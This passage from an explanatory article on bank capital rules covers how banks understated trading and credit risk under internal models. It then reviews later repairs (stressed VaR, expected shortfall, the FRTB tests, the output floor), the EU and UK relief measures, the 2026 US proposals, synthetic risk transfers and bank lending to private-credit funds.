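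Banks with little equity were about 30% less likely on average to make the more conservative choices. Many banks have moved towards historical simulation, which needs few assumptions and is easier to explain. Those advantages do not depend on how much capital a bank has, so they do not explain why banks with little equity would favour it. In countries with more supervisors per bank, banks with little equity chose much the same models as others. The latest version of the study, *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), adds that banks using a less conservative simulation method reported less market risk but actually had more. If so, their low figures do not simply reflect safer positions.

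### Changing the model

A bank needs its supervisor's approval to make a substantial change to its model, and it usually mentions the change in its reports. Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, counted 252 such changes at the same 17 banks from 2002 to 2019, of which 146 lowered required capital. Only three banks tightened their models more often than they loosened them. Credit Suisse made the most changes, 36.

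From the end of 2013, some banks also published how much their model changes altered required capital. On average, a change to a softer model lowered it by more than $125 million, and a change to a stricter one raised it by just over $50 million. The extra capital required because of exceptions averaged about $11 million a quarter. The comparison is rough, because the $11 million is a minimum estimate and the average includes many quarters with no penalty. A change that lowers required capital can also make a model more accurate, if the old model overstated risk as badly as the calm-year figures suggest.

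Sizova estimates that each extra exception in the past year made a bank about 4 percentage points less likely to switch to a stricter model, even though penalties should push banks with poor models towards stricter ones. This result is fragile, because an earlier draft (Sizova 2021) found that banks became slightly more likely to make such a switch. In both drafts, Sizova concludes that the multiplier gives banks only a weak incentive to improve their models. Banks normally had fewer exceptions after changing their model, but about four times as many followed a change if the bank already had a raised multiplier.

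In 2013 the United States introduced a market risk rule meant to capture trading risk better. Afterwards American banks reported about 35% less risk than the other banks in the sample, yet had about 50% more exceptions. They may have traded less, partly because a separate law, the Volcker rule, restricted trading, but that would explain the lower figures and not the additional exceptions. Sizova suggests that the new rule's complexity gave banks more room to misreport. She also found less under-reporting in countries where supervisors received more training.

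### The case that penalties can work

*Banks' Next Top Model* also gives a theory of good penalties. Suppose a safe bank has a 1% chance of a large loss and a risky one a 5% chance, and reporting low risk saves either of them $2 million in capital costs. The regulator fines a bank $50 million if it reports low risk and then has a large loss. The expected fine is $0.5 million for the safe bank and $2.5 million for the risky one, so only the safe bank gains by reporting low risk. The heaviest penalties should therefore fall on banks that report the least risk and then have large losses. The Basel multiplier instead adds the least capital when the reported risk is lowest.

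Domenico Cuoco and Hong Liu were more optimistic about the existing rules. In *An analysis of VaR-based capital requirements* (2006), they studied a bank that chooses both its trades and the value-at-risk it reports, and concluded that the rules can be very effective in limiting risk and in getting banks to reveal it. In their 2004 draft, the bank is averse to risk, has insured deposits and can walk away from its debts. Every day it reports a figure, and its capital must stay above that figure times the multiplier, plus a charge for credit risk. The number of exceptions each year sets the next year's multiplier. The bank also pays a fine for each exception, in proportion to how far the loss exceeds the reported figure.

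In Cuoco and Liu's model, capital rules never increased the bank's overall risk or its chance of default for any of the values they tried. An investor's worst losses could grow under Basak and Shapiro's fixed limit, but here the bank's room to trade shrinks as its capital falls. Whether the bank reports too much or too little risk depends on its multiplier, its exceptions so far and the time left in the year. This is consistent with the overstated figures of calm years.

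The fines are the main deterrent to under-reporting. Cuoco and Liu (2004) note that without them the bank would report a value-at-risk of zero, since its capital requirement would then be four times zero. With a fine of 1% of the excess loss, a bank with even mild risk aversion never reports less than its true 90% value-at-risk. With normally distributed losses, though, the 90% figure is only 55% of the 99% figure that the rules require. A bank with a true 99% value-at-risk of $10 million could therefore report $5.5 million without going below its true 90% figure.

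Suppose capital costs a bank 5 cents a year more per dollar than debt, and ignore the threat of a higher multiplier. Reporting one more dollar of one-day value-at-risk requires about $9.50 of capital, which costs the bank 47 cents a year. A bank that reports its true 99% value-at-risk has an average of 2.5 exceptions a year, and reporting an extra dollar reduces the fined loss by a dollar each time. To deter under-reporting, the fine would therefore have to be about 19 cents per dollar of excess loss, which is 19 times the rate that Cuoco and Liu used.

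In practice, supervisors rarely fine banks for exceptions. Cuoco and Liu meant their fines to represent damage to a bank's reputation and any other action a supervisor might take, and Sizova's figures suggest that these penalties were weak for most banks. Under-capitalised banks behaved like others where there were more supervisors, which suggests that strong scrutiny works, as the theory predicts.

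Other assumptions make honesty easier in the model than in practice. Volatility is constant and the bank knows it, so it never faces a sudden change like the one in 2007. The regulator sees the bank's true trading loss, whereas most real banks mixed fees into the reported figure. The bank cannot issue new shares, so it cannot under-report risk to put off raising capital until a better time, the motive that Begley and colleagues emphasise.

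The model also assumes that the regulator always imposes the penalty. When markets fell sharply at the start of the pandemic in early 2020, supervisors including the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Swiss regulator agreed to disregard that quarter's exceptions when setting capital requirements. This was reasonable, because almost any risk model would have failed and higher requirements might have forced banks to sell assets. But a bank that expects the same treatment in the next crisis has less reason to report its risk fully when a low figure is worth most. Begley and colleagues had proposed comparing each bank's exceptions with the average of other banks in the same quarter. That would excuse exceptions caused by a shock that hit every bank and still penalise a bank with far more exceptions than its competitors.

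## 2009 to 2026: expected shortfall, floors and other repairs to the models

The Basel Committee began to repair the trading-book rules in July 2009. Its changes since then have addressed model choice, position choice and placement, the three ways of lowering measured risk. By 2026 the final version's requirements for internal models were so demanding that few banks wanted to use them, and European and British regulators were loosening the rules before they had fully taken effect.

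### A second value-at-risk and a charge for defaults

Under the 1996 rules, a bank that fitted its model to a calm year got a low value-at-risk and a low capital requirement. The 2009 package, known as Basel 2.5, was mainly a remedy for this kind of model choice. It required each bank to calculate a stressed value-at-risk as well, by applying the price movements of a very bad twelve months, such as 2008, to its current positions. Required capital became the sum of two parts:

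K = max( VaR₍t−1₎, m × average VaR ) + max( sVaR₍t−1₎, m × average sVaR ).

Suppose the bank with a true one-day value-at-risk of $10 million has a stressed figure of $25 million. Over ten days these become $31.6 million and $79.1 million, so with a multiplier of 3 the bank needs $332 million of capital. If it reports a value-at-risk of $7 million, it has about 13 exceptions a year and its multiplier rises to 4. Under the 1996 rules, underreporting still lowered its capital requirement. Under the 2009 rules, the higher multiplier also applies to the stressed figure, which the bank has not lowered, so its requirement rises to $405 million.

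A bank can still gain from a method that lowers both value-at-risk and stressed value-at-risk. If both are 30% too low, a multiplier of 4 leaves the bank's requirement about 7% below that of a bank that reports accurately and has a multiplier of 3. Stressed value-at-risk also does little to stop a bank from holding assets that happened to do well in the chosen stress year.

The package also added the incremental risk charge, which covers defaults and downgrades over a year at 99.9% confidence, the same period and confidence level as the formula for loans. Since 1996 a bank had needed far less capital for a company's short-term debt in its trading book than for a loan to the same company, and the charge was meant to reduce the incentive to place credit risk there. The same package introduced the comprehensive risk measure that caused problems for JPMorgan's London office in 2012.

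In its consultation paper *CP9/26* (2026), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, calls Basel 2.5 "a necessary short-term fix" and says it made the rules much more fragmented. This can go wrong because every boundary between charges gives a bank another chance to choose where to place its positions, as in Hagan's plan to sort JPMorgan's index positions between two of the new charges.

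### The leverage ratio

The Basel III accord of 2010 added a requirement that no risk model can lower. A bank's Tier 1 capital must be at least 3% of its total exposure, which includes assets, loan commitments and guarantees, regardless of their risk weights. Before the crisis, a bank with $8 of capital could hold $500 of AAA tranches, a leverage ratio of 1.6%. Under the 3% minimum, it can hold at most $267.

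The risk-weighted rules require at least 6% Tier 1 capital, so the 3% leverage ratio requires more capital whenever a bank's average risk weight is below 50%. A bank in that position can't reduce its required capital by lowering its weights further. But it needs the same 3% for a Treasury bond as for a risky loan, which brings back the incentive under the 1988 rules to choose the riskier asset. The Committee therefore set the ratio low and treated it as a backstop.

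### Expected shortfall in place of value-at-risk

In January 2016 the Committee adopted a full rewrite of the trading-book rules, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), and published a revised version in January 2019. Both versions replace value-at-risk at 99% with expected shortfall at 97.5%, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases.

Replacing 99% value-at-risk with 97.5% expected shortfall makes little difference for ordinary positions. If results are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the two measures are 2.33σ and 2.34σ. For a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, they are 2.61σ and 2.73σ. The new measure is meant to influence which positions banks choose, and it matters most for positions with a small chance of a huge loss.

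The bet described earlier pays a premium of $1 and costs $100 with probability 0.8%. The worst 2.5% of cases are made up of the 0.8% in which the bank loses $99 and another 1.7% in which it gains $1. Expected shortfall is therefore (0.8 × 99 − 1.7 × 1) / 2.5 = $31, whereas value-at-risk was minus $1.

| Position | Value-at-risk at 99% | Expected shortfall at 97.5% |
|---|---|---|
| One bet | −$1 | $31 |
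| One bet, ten times the size | −$10 | $310 |
| One bet paying out $1,000 for the same premium | −$1 | $319 |
| 100 independent bets | $200 | $241 |
| One bet, 100 times the size | −$100 | $3,100 |
| A 4% chance of losing $100, in one company | $100 | $100 |
| The same risk divided among five companies (total) | $0 | $160 |

Under expected shortfall, a larger bet needs more capital, and a hundred independent bets need far less than one giant bet. Dividing a loss among five companies so that each bears all of it in a fifth of the cases reduced the total value-at-risk to zero, but it raises the total expected shortfall from $100 to $160. If each company instead takes a fifth of the loss whenever it occurs, the total stays at $100, so the owners cannot gain by splitting the loss.

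Expected shortfall does not always reward diversification. When the total chance of a payout is below 2.5%, expected shortfall at the 97.5% level depends only on the average payout, for a given premium. Suppose a bank collects $1 for a bet that has a 0.8% chance of making it pay out $100. Two independent bets of this kind and one bet of double the size both have an expected shortfall of $62, although the bank is 125 times more likely to lose $198 on the single bet.

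Banks had been measuring losses over ten days, which was far too short for positions like UBS's super-senior tranches, so the Committee changed this too. The new rules assign each kind of risk a liquidity horizon of 10 to 120 days. The horizon is 10 days for the share prices of large companies and 60 days for the credit spreads of weak companies. If a position is exposed only to a 60-day risk, the rules multiply its ten-day expected shortfall by √6, or about 2.45.

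Banks must calibrate expected shortfall to a year of stress, so one stressed measure replaces the ordinary and stressed value-at-risk that Basel 2.5 added together. They may count only half the benefit of offsets between broad classes of risk, such as shares and interest rates. This limits what a bank can gain by assuming optimistic correlations between classes, but it would not have affected JPMorgan's London trades, because both sides were credit positions.

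### Tests of the models

Supervisors still count exceptions against value-at-risk, because each day either produces an exception or does not, while an average of rare losses is much harder to check. The multiplier now runs from 1.5 to 2, so its maximum is still a third above its minimum, and a loss of $990 still counts as one exception. But banks can no longer add fee income to the results they test, and they must count exceptions both with and without intraday trading and use the higher number. These changes address the steady income that Frésard and colleagues found was hiding exceptions.

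The profit-and-loss attribution test is another remedy for model choice. For each trading desk, a bank compares daily results from the risk model, which uses a simplified list of prices and formulas, with daily results from the full pricing systems that the traders use. The Spearman correlation measures how closely the two series agree in ranking the days, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic measures the largest gap between their distributions. A desk fails if the correlation is below 0.70 or the statistic is above 0.12.

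JPMorgan's spreadsheet error halved every price movement. If the same formula had fed this test, the correlation would still have been perfect, because halving does not change the order of the days. For normally distributed results, however, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic would have been about 0.16, and the desk would have failed. A model that shrank every movement by 30% would score about 0.085 and clearly pass. The test can therefore detect an error as large as JPMorgan's, but a bank could understate risk by a quarter without failing it.

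The rules also let a bank model a risk factor, such as the credit spread of one company, only if the bank can document at least 24 actual prices in a year, with at least four in every 90-day period, or at least 100 prices in all. Otherwise the bank must instead hold capital against a stress scenario for that factor. A bank has the most freedom to pick a convenient estimate where data is scarce. The Committee barred internal models for securitisations altogether.

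Supervisors now approve models desk by desk, and a desk that fails its tests moves automatically to the standard formula. Previously, a supervisor who distrusted one desk's model had to either tolerate it or withdraw permission more widely, and few banks can have found the threat of withdrawal credible.

The rules on where banks place positions are stricter too. The Committee listed instruments that normally belong in the trading book, and a bank needs its supervisor's approval to move a position between the trading book and the rest of the bank. If a move lowers required capital, the bank must hold the difference as an extra charge.

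### The output floor

In December 2017 the Committee completed Basel III with an output floor, which requires a bank's total risk-weighted assets under its internal models to be at least 72.5% of the total under the standard formulas. The floor covers both loans and trading. It limits how much a bank can gain from its choice of model, and a bank already at the floor gains nothing by lowering its estimates further.

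The German loans that Behn and colleagues studied show roughly how strong the floor is. An unsecured company loan with a standard weight of 100% needs €8 of capital per €100, so the floor is €5.80. For the quarter of loans with the lowest reported default probabilities, banks' estimates led to a requirement of €1.90, while actual default rates would have required €6.10. If a bank made only loans like these, the floor would remove most of the understatement.

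But the floor applies to the bank's total. Suppose a bank holds equal amounts of all four groups of loans in that study. Its estimates give an average charge of €6.50 per €100, which is above the floor, while actual default rates give €9.40. The high charges on the riskiest loans offset the low charges on the safest, so the floor does not raise the bank's requirement.

Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, estimated that the full floor would raise EU banks' risk-weighted assets by about 8% on average by 2033. At a capital requirement of 8%, an extra €500 billion of risk-weighted assets requires €40 billion of capital. US regulators have rejected the floor, which, according to *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026), leaves the EU with difficult decisions.

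### A remaining gap in expected shortfall

For a bet with premium π, payout L and probability p of at most 2.5%, expected shortfall is

ES = pL / 0.025 − π.

It is zero or less when the premium π is at least 40 times the average payout pL. The bet in the table has an average payout of 80 cents, so it would need a premium of at least $32 to require no capital, and few buyers would pay that much for protection.

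However, p in this formula is the probability in the bank's model. For a premium of $1 and a payout of $100, expected shortfall is zero or less if the model puts the chance of a payout at 0.025% (one in 4,000) or less. At 0.02%, one bet has an expected shortfall of minus 20 cents, and ten such bets have one of minus $2. Each extra bet therefore lowers required capital, as it did under value-at-risk.

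A bank can get such an estimate without tampering with anything. A model that replays one year of past data assigns zero probability to anything that did not happen that year. An event with a true daily chance of 0.1% will be missing from a year of 250 days 78% of the time. Using a stressed year helps, but only with the kinds of stress that occurred in that year.

In *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, the mathematicians John Armstrong and Damiano Brigo ask when a risk limit fails completely. They consider the worst trader a risk manager could face, one who cares only about average gains and, much like a shareholder with limited liability, does not suffer from losses. They call a limit ineffective if, whatever the budget, this trader can find permitted positions with as large an average gain as the trader likes. The budget can even be negative, so a trader deep in debt could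 pay it all off and still face no cap on average gains.

Their theorem concerns positions that cost nothing or less, have a measured risk of zero or less, and have some chance of a gain. They call such a position a ρ-arbitrage, where ρ is the risk measure. A limit based on a coherent measure is ineffective exactly when the market offers one. To see why, suppose a trader already holds Y and adds λ units of a ρ-arbitrage X. By subadditivity and positive homogeneity,

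ρ(Y + λX) ≤ ρ(Y) + λρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).

The trader can make λ arbitrarily large without reaching the limit. This is because the measure is positively homogeneous, meaning that measured risk is proportional to position size, so if a small position has zero or negative measured risk, any larger multiple of it does too. The theorem also assumes that the trader can buy any quantity at the same price, which is impossible in a real market.

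Whether such positions exist depends on the market. If all returns are normally distributed and expected shortfall is measured at 97.5%, such a position requires a portfolio whose expected return above the risk-free rate is at least 2.34 times its standard deviation. At 99%, the threshold is 2.67, which Armstrong and Brigo consider unrealistic over a year or less.

In a complete market, where a trader can buy any pattern of payoffs, the gap opens if some outcome's price is at least 40 times its probability. In the Black-Scholes model, the standard way to price options, that ratio rises without limit as share prices fall towards zero, so expected-shortfall limits are ineffective at every confidence level.

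This result sounds worse than it is. If shares earn an extra return of 0.4 standard deviations a year, the ratio reaches 40 only when the market ends the year more than nine standard deviations below its expected level. Under the model, the chance of that is less than one in 10²⁰, and no exchange sells a contract on that outcome.

Armstrong and Brigo's test on real prices is more worrying. They took the buying and selling prices of all exchange-traded options on the S&P 500 that expired on 22 March 2014, quoted on each day of one week in February. They then searched for option portfolios that cost nothing and had no measured risk, using two probability models for the index: a common statistical model fitted to past returns, and a model fitted to the option prices.

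The search found such portfolios on every day and with both models, even when expected shortfall covered only the worst 0.39% of cases or fewer. A limit that averages the worst 2.5% is looser, so it would have failed too. Repeated runs of the first model gave different thresholds for the same day, as low as 0.01% in one run and 0.19% in another, so the exact numbers mean little. The search also does not account for how few contracts are on offer at each quoted price. But it shows how easily a computer can find positions to which a reasonable-looking model assigns no risk.

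### Limits that grow faster than the position

Armstrong and Brigo prove that a limit on expected utility does better. The limit weights large losses more than proportionally, and in a market with finitely many assets it is ineffective only if traders can make money without risk.

For example, suppose a bank may not let its average squared loss exceed 10,000. One of the $100 bets contributes 0.8% × 99² = 78, and ten bets on the same event contribute 7,841, a hundred times as much. The bank can therefore sell at most 11 bets on that event. If its model uses a probability of 0.02% instead of 0.8%, it can sell 71. A probability 40 times too low lets the bank sell about six times as many bets under this limit, whereas under expected shortfall the same error removes the limit altogether.

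Convex measures that are not proportional to size can work in the same way. But they require a large bank to hold more capital per dollar of risk than a small one, which gives it a reason to split itself up. Artzner and his co-authors had argued for subadditivity partly to prevent this. Armstrong and Brigo reply that the argument is somewhat weaker since the crisis, and that larger institutions ought to meet stricter limits. Both sides have a point, but Weber's results suggest that splitting is the smaller danger if supervisors consolidate groups well.

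Martin Herdegen and Nazem Khan (2021) prove a more general result in *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures*. Any risk measure proportional to position size will fail in some market without ordinary arbitrage, unless it is as strict as assuming the worst possible outcome. A measure that strict would forbid almost all banking. In their example, returns are normally distributed and the best portfolio earns 2.5 standard deviations, which would make expected shortfall fail at Basel's level. No ordinary investment earns that much over a year, but an over-fitted model can report that one does.

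Pablo Koch-Medina and Cosimo Munari argued in 2016 that expected shortfall can also mislead about how bad a failure would be. If one company loses $10 in its worst 2.5% of cases, and another loses $1,000 with probability 0.025% and otherwise breaks even, both have an expected shortfall of $10. With $10 of capital, the first company always pays its debts, but the second leaves its lenders $990 short in one year out of 4,000. Koch-Medina and Munari recommend caution in using the measure for capital rules, though they do not reject it.

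Expected shortfall also depends more on the model than value-at-risk does, because it averages the rarest losses, for which there is the least data. Rehman, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing selected cryptocurrencies spillover effects on global financial indices*, found that range value-at-risk, which leaves out the very worst outcomes, did better than expected shortfall on model error and regulatory arbitrage. Their data covered only a few portfolios of cryptocurrencies and share indices. But Weber showed that a group can hide its losses in whatever a measure leaves out, so under range value-at-risk it could hide them in the very worst outcomes.

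The output floor limits how much a bank can reduce its required capital by using a model that understates risk. Once the floor binds, a bank whose model assigns no risk to a very large position must still hold capital equal to 72.5% of the standard charge.

### Few banks apply

The new rules on internal models were meant for the largest trading banks, but most of them have decided not to use them. In the UK, 13 firms have approval under the old rules. Only a small number are applying under the new ones, according to the cost-benefit analysis in the PRA's *Appendix 1* (2026). The PRA had expected some decline because the standard formula has improved, but called the number "surprisingly small". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) refers to "very limited adoption worldwide".

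Canada and Japan were among the first countries to apply the rules. According to *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026), Bank of Montreal and UBS chose the standard formula but still hoped their regulators would adopt softer modelling rules like those proposed in the United States.

### Delays and relief in the EU and the UK

The Committee's members first agreed to apply the trading-book rules from January 2022, then moved the date to 2023 because of the pandemic. The EU required banks to report the new figures before using them to set capital. Banks were due to start using them for capital in January 2025, but the EU postponed that date twice, to January 2027, mainly because the United States had not adopted the rules.

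By June 2026 the Commission had used up its power to postpone, so it adopted temporary relief for 2027 to 2029. A bank whose requirement would rise may multiply it by a bank-specific factor that lowers it to the Basel 2.5 level. Reuters reported in *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) that the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority had agreed to the measures, and that EU governments and the European Parliament had up to six months to veto them.

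The UK plans to apply most of the package from January 2027 and the new rules on models from January 2028. Until then, firms keep their existing approvals, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026). In June 2026 the PRA proposed softening the rules on models. The table compares the proposed rules with the original standard.

| | Basel standard | EU relief, 2027 to 2029 | UK proposal, from 2028 |
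|---|---|---|---|
| Desk fails the attribution test | Moves to the standard formula | No effect on capital | No automatic effect for three years |
| Prices needed in a year | 24 | 2 | 24, or 16 for risks with a horizon over 20 days |
| Too few prices | Outside the model, with a separate charge | Longer horizon if there are at least 2 | Stays in the model with an added charge, if the data are good enough |
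| Limit on the overall cost | A partial cap, based on the standard formula | The Basel 2.5 requirement | The standard formula's requirement, with permission |

The EU partly compensates for thin price data by lengthening the horizon used to calculate the charge. A bank divides 250 by the number of prices and rounds up to the next horizon. With ten prices, the result is 25 days, which rounds up to 40 and doubles the ten-day charge. The EU also lets banks set the default probability of the safest governments to zero in their models, to match the standard formula.

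*Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that the relief has done little to encourage use of the internal model approach (IMA) in Europe. The Commission has begun to plan permanent changes. Participants at a workshop in October 2026 discussed revisions to the attribution test and the default charge, and the European Banking Authority may publish its advice before the end of the year, according to *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end* (Wilkes, 2026), published on 24 November. On 3 December, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Commission would probably drop a discount on the standard formula, while dealers wanted the formula to recognise more diversification. *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that risk managers expected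 reform to bring back models on only a limited number of desks.

### Whether the repairs overshot

Banks argue that the new tests reject good models and that the capital charge for risk factors with thin data is too high. The PRA partly agrees. In its data, this charge makes up a large part of capital under the new models and covers far more risk factors than the PRA's earlier approach would suggest. The PRA also says parts of the rules may be more costly than the Committee intended.

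A simple example illustrates the banks' complaint that hedging can make a desk fail the attribution test. Suppose the part of a desk's daily results that its risk model explains has a standard deviation of $10 million, and factors the model omits add independent results with a standard deviation of $2 million. The modelled results and the desk's full results then have a correlation of 0.98. If hedging cuts the explained part to $2 million and leaves the rest unchanged, the desk's total risk falls by nearly three quarters, but the rank correlation drops to about 0.69 and the desk fails.

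A supervisor could read the same result differently. The hedged desk has little risk left, but the model misses half of its variance. JPMorgan's London desk was in a similar position in 2012, when its measures showed two large positions cancelling out but nearly all the danger lay in the difference between them. A desk that fails the test after hedging may be safe, or it may have moved its risk into something the model does not capture. Because the test alone cannot distinguish these cases, it is reasonable to collect more data before the test affects capital, but not to abandon it.

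Much of the evidence for overshooting comes from banks and their trade associations, which gain from lower requirements. AFME (2026), the association for Europe's wholesale banks, welcomed the EU multiplier because it offsets any increase until 2029. The Commission justifies the relief by pointing to competition with American and British banks, and does not argue that trading risk has fallen. The independent panel that reviewed the PRA's analysis doubted that the changes would lead banks to use models more, and was not convinced they would make the UK more competitive.

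Both sides can explain the low number of applications. Good models may be failing badly designed tests, or banks that valued their old models mainly for lowering required capital may be giving them up because those savings are gone. The PRA says the stricter standards respond to a view that some firms had obtained lower risk weights without high modelling standards. Banks' own cost estimates would help to settle the question, but they are not public.

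Giving up models also has drawbacks. The 1996 rules tied a bank's required capital to the model it used to run its business, but a bank on the standard formula manages its risk with one measure and calculates its capital with another. The PRA warns that such banks may move towards activities for which the formula requires little capital, and that they could book trades in more complicated ways across companies and countries.

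## 2009 to 2026: standard formulas and stress tests in place of banks' models

American regulators have been more wary of banks' credit models than European regulators have. They let the largest banks use these models, but also made them apply standard formulas and meet whichever capital requirement was higher. Since 2009 they have also run stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate what each large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. By December 2026 US regulators were close to dropping banks' credit models altogether. The Federal Reserve had also agreed to publish its stress-test models, parts of which it had long kept secret to stop banks from tailoring their holdings to them.

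### Calculating capital twice

The largest and most international US banks, which regulators call Category I and II, calculate two capital ratios and are held to the lower one. The first uses standard risk weights, including 100% for almost all company loans. The second uses the bank's own estimates of default and loss, and adds a modelled charge for operational risk, such as losses from fraud, lawsuits and failed systems. *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, traces this practice to the Collins Amendment in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which makes the ordinary capital rules a minimum for every bank.

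Suppose a bank has $100 billion of company loans, which count as $100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard formula. If the bank estimates an average default probability of 1%, its own models give the loans a weight of 92.3%, and operational risk adds $25 billion, for a total of $117.3 billion. The bank needs capital equal to 8% of the larger figure, or $9.4 billion. If it lowers its default estimate to 0.5%, the total from its models falls to $94.6 billion. The standard figure is now larger, so the bank needs $8 billion, and lowering the estimate further doesn't reduce that.

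This limits gaming more tightly than the Basel output floor, which is set at 72.5% of the requirement under the standard formula. But when the standard formula sets the requirement, a loan to a strong company needs as much capital as a loan to a weak one, as it did under the 1988 rules.

### The proposals of 2023 and 2026

In July 2023 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency proposed to end the use of banks' own models for credit and operational risk. The agencies estimated that the plan would raise required common equity by about 16% across the banks affected and 19% for the largest. Banks campaigned hard against it, and the agencies never adopted it.

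On 19 March 2026 the agencies proposed a replacement. The Federal Reserve's *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (2026), a staff memo, describes three proposals: new capital rules for the largest banks, a revised surcharge for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system, and changes to the standard formula for other banks. The Federal Reserve's board approved them by 6 votes to 1. Michael Barr, who led the 2023 effort as vice chair for supervision, voted against them.

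The largest banks would make one calculation instead of two. Standard weights would cover credit risk. A formula would set the charge for operational risk from three-year averages of a bank's income and expenses, with its operational losses included. Only trading risk would still involve models, in what Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) calls a "more restrictive hybrid approach" that combines a standard formula with models based on expected shortfall.

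Banks' own judgement would still count for company loans. A loan to a company that the bank rates as investment grade would carry a weight of 65% instead of 100%, provided the bank's rating system meets set standards. Moving a borrower across that line would cut the capital for a $100 loan from $8 to $5.20. Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank could gain a little by shading any estimate, and the German loan study found the worst shading among the safest borrowers. With a single boundary, shading the estimates for very safe companies would gain the bank nothing, because they would get the same weight as barely investment-grade ones. The incentive to shade would be concentrated on companies close to the line.

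The current US formula also has boundaries like this. An undrawn credit line to a company counts at 20% of its size if it runs a year or less, and at 50% if it runs longer. A $100 line therefore needs $1.60 of capital at 364 days and $4 at 366 days, which is one reason 364-day credit lines are so common. The March proposal would drop this distinction for the largest banks.

The agencies estimate that the new rules, the smaller surcharge and the planned changes to the stress test would together cut the largest banks' required common equity by about 4.8%. Regional banks' requirements would fall by 5.3%. According to Mondaq's *Loosening the Reins*, the new formulas alone would change requirements by only 1.4%, so most of the reduction comes from the surcharge and the stress test. The formulas would raise the charges for trading and operational risk, but the Federal Reserve expects its stress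 test to require less capital against the same risks.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected the Fed to finalise the rules that month, according to *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year* (Schroeder, 2026). *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter that cites the board's meeting notice, gives 10 December as the date of the vote. As of 6 December, the board had not adopted the rules.

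### Selling the risk and keeping the loans

A bank that can't choose its risk weights can still lower its required capital by changing which positions it holds and where it holds them. In a synthetic risk transfer, a bank keeps its loans but pays investors to bear some of the losses. Suppose it has $1 billion of company loans, which need $80 million of capital. It sells investors $125 million of credit-linked notes for cash and deducts any losses on the loans from what it repays them, so the investors bear the first $125 million of losses. Under the US securitisation formula, the remaining $875 million gets the minimum risk weight of 20%, and required capital falls to $14 million.

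The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 put the loans and other assets covered by such deals since 2016 at more than $1.1 trillion, almost two thirds of them in Europe. The amount still outstanding is smaller because contracts expire. In the United States, banks that issue the notes themselves have needed special permission to count them. Under the March 2026 proposal, notes that meet set criteria would count automatically, and the minimum weight would fall from 20% to 15%. In the example, required capital could then fall to $10.5 million.

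There is a good case that these deals move real risk. AIG's swaps left the likely losses with the bank, whereas credit-linked notes cover the losses that come first. The bank already has the investors' cash, so it need not worry whether they can pay. In the example, the $125 million is also more than the $80 million of capital it replaces. US banks' losses on business loans have stayed below 3% a year even in the worst recessions since the mid-1980s, so it would take several such years in a row to use up the notes.

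The case is weaker when the investors borrow from banks. The International Monetary Fund reported that banks were lending to credit funds that bought other banks' notes. Suppose the investors in the example put up $50 million and borrow the other $75 million from a second bank, with the notes as security. The table shows what happens if 10% of the loan pool is lost.

| | Bank keeps the risk | Investors use their own money | Investors borrow 60% from another bank |
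|---|---|---|---|
| Required capital at all banks | $80m | $14m | $20m |
| Loss to investors | $0 | $100m | $50m |
| Loss to all banks | $100m | $0 | $50m |

In the last case, the banking system still bears half the loss, with a quarter of the capital. The $20 million figure is based on a 100% weight for the second bank's loan, and a lower weight would widen the gap between the system's losses and its capital. Each bank's accounts would look sound, and a supervisor would have to combine the two banks' positions to see the problem.

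The protection may also expire before the loans are repaid. A bank that needs to renew it in a recession will have to pay much more or raise capital when that is hardest. Banks also choose which loans to include, and a 100% risk weight makes the deal most attractive for safe loans, because investors charge little to cover them. The loans left out will therefore tend to be riskier. Jackson and colleagues described the same cherry-picking in the securitisations of the 1990s.

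### Lending to the funds that lend to companies

Private-credit funds raise money from pension funds, insurers and wealthy people and lend it directly to companies, often ones with weak credit ratings. The funds also borrow from banks. A bank that lends $65 directly to such a company needs $5.20 of capital. Suppose instead that a fund puts $100 of similar loans into a separate company, and the bank lends that company $65, to be repaid before the fund gets anything. The regulator can treat the bank's loan as the senior part of a securitisation, with a 20% risk weight, so the bank needs only $1.04 of capital. The 2026 proposal could reduce this to 78 cents, while a direct loan to a weaker company would still need $5.20.

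Federal Reserve economists estimated in 2025 that large US banks' lending commitments to private-credit vehicles rose from about $8 billion in early 2013 to about $95 billion at the end of 2024. Banks' loans to all non-bank financial firms passed $1 trillion in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's weekly data, but much of that went to mortgage companies, consumer lenders and other firms with different risks.

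Much of the lower charge is justified, because the fund absorbs the first 35% of losses. With $5.20 of capital, a bank could make $65 of direct loans to companies or $325 of senior loans to funds. It would lose more on the senior loans only if the loans to companies lost more than about 40% of their value. For the AAA tranches that banks bought before 2008, the figure was about 24%. In *Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit*, Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein (2025) found that business development companies, which are funds that lend to mid-sized firms, had median capital of about 36% of risk-weighted assets, far more than banks are required to have. They argue that capital rules make it more profitable for banks to lend to these funds than to the firms.

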